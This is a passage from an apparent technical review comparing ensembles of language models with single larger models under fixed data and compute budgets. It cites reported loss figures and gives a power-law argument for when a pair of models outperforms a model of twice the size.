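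Baron and colleagues, who also used 100 million tokens, treated the single model more fairly by tuning its learning rate and weight decay for each model size and number of passes. An earlier recipe, which kept these settings fixed and used no ensembles, reached its lowest loss of 3.35 at a budget of $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations and got worse at larger budgets. Their own recipe reached 3.27 at the same budget and less than 3.20 at ten times that budget. These gains come from both better tuning and ensembling, so they do not measure the effect of ensembling alone. Baron and colleagues attribute the continued improvement at large budgets to adding ensemble members.

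In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' experiments, which used ordinary training and mostly plentiful text, most ensembles of two or three models had a higher loss than one larger model with the same total number of parameters or the same training compute. Ensembling helped much less than in the other results, probably because a larger model keeps improving when text is plentiful. With Kim and colleagues' 200 million tokens and the usual weight decay, by contrast, making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, which left much more room for an ensemble to do better.

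The gap between ensembles and larger models did narrow as the models grew. Suppose that the avoidable loss of a model with N parameters is $aN^{-\alpha}$ and that the spread of a very large ensemble of such models is $cN^{-\gamma}$. A pair gets half of that spread, so it beats a single model of twice the size when

$$\frac c2N^{-\gamma}>a\left(1-2^{-\alpha}\right)N^{-\alpha}.$$

In the fits by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, γ was between 0.08 and 0.20 and always smaller than α. Making the members ten times larger reduced the spread by only 17% to 37%, while their shared error fell faster. If both trends continue, the errors of larger models will be less correlated, and above some size the pair will always outperform the larger model. For ordinary text, that size is mostly beyond the range they tested, and the estimated share of common error depends on how predictable text really is. On specialised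 material such as chess games, music notation and formal proofs, where the members disagreed more, some ensembles already outperformed the larger model.
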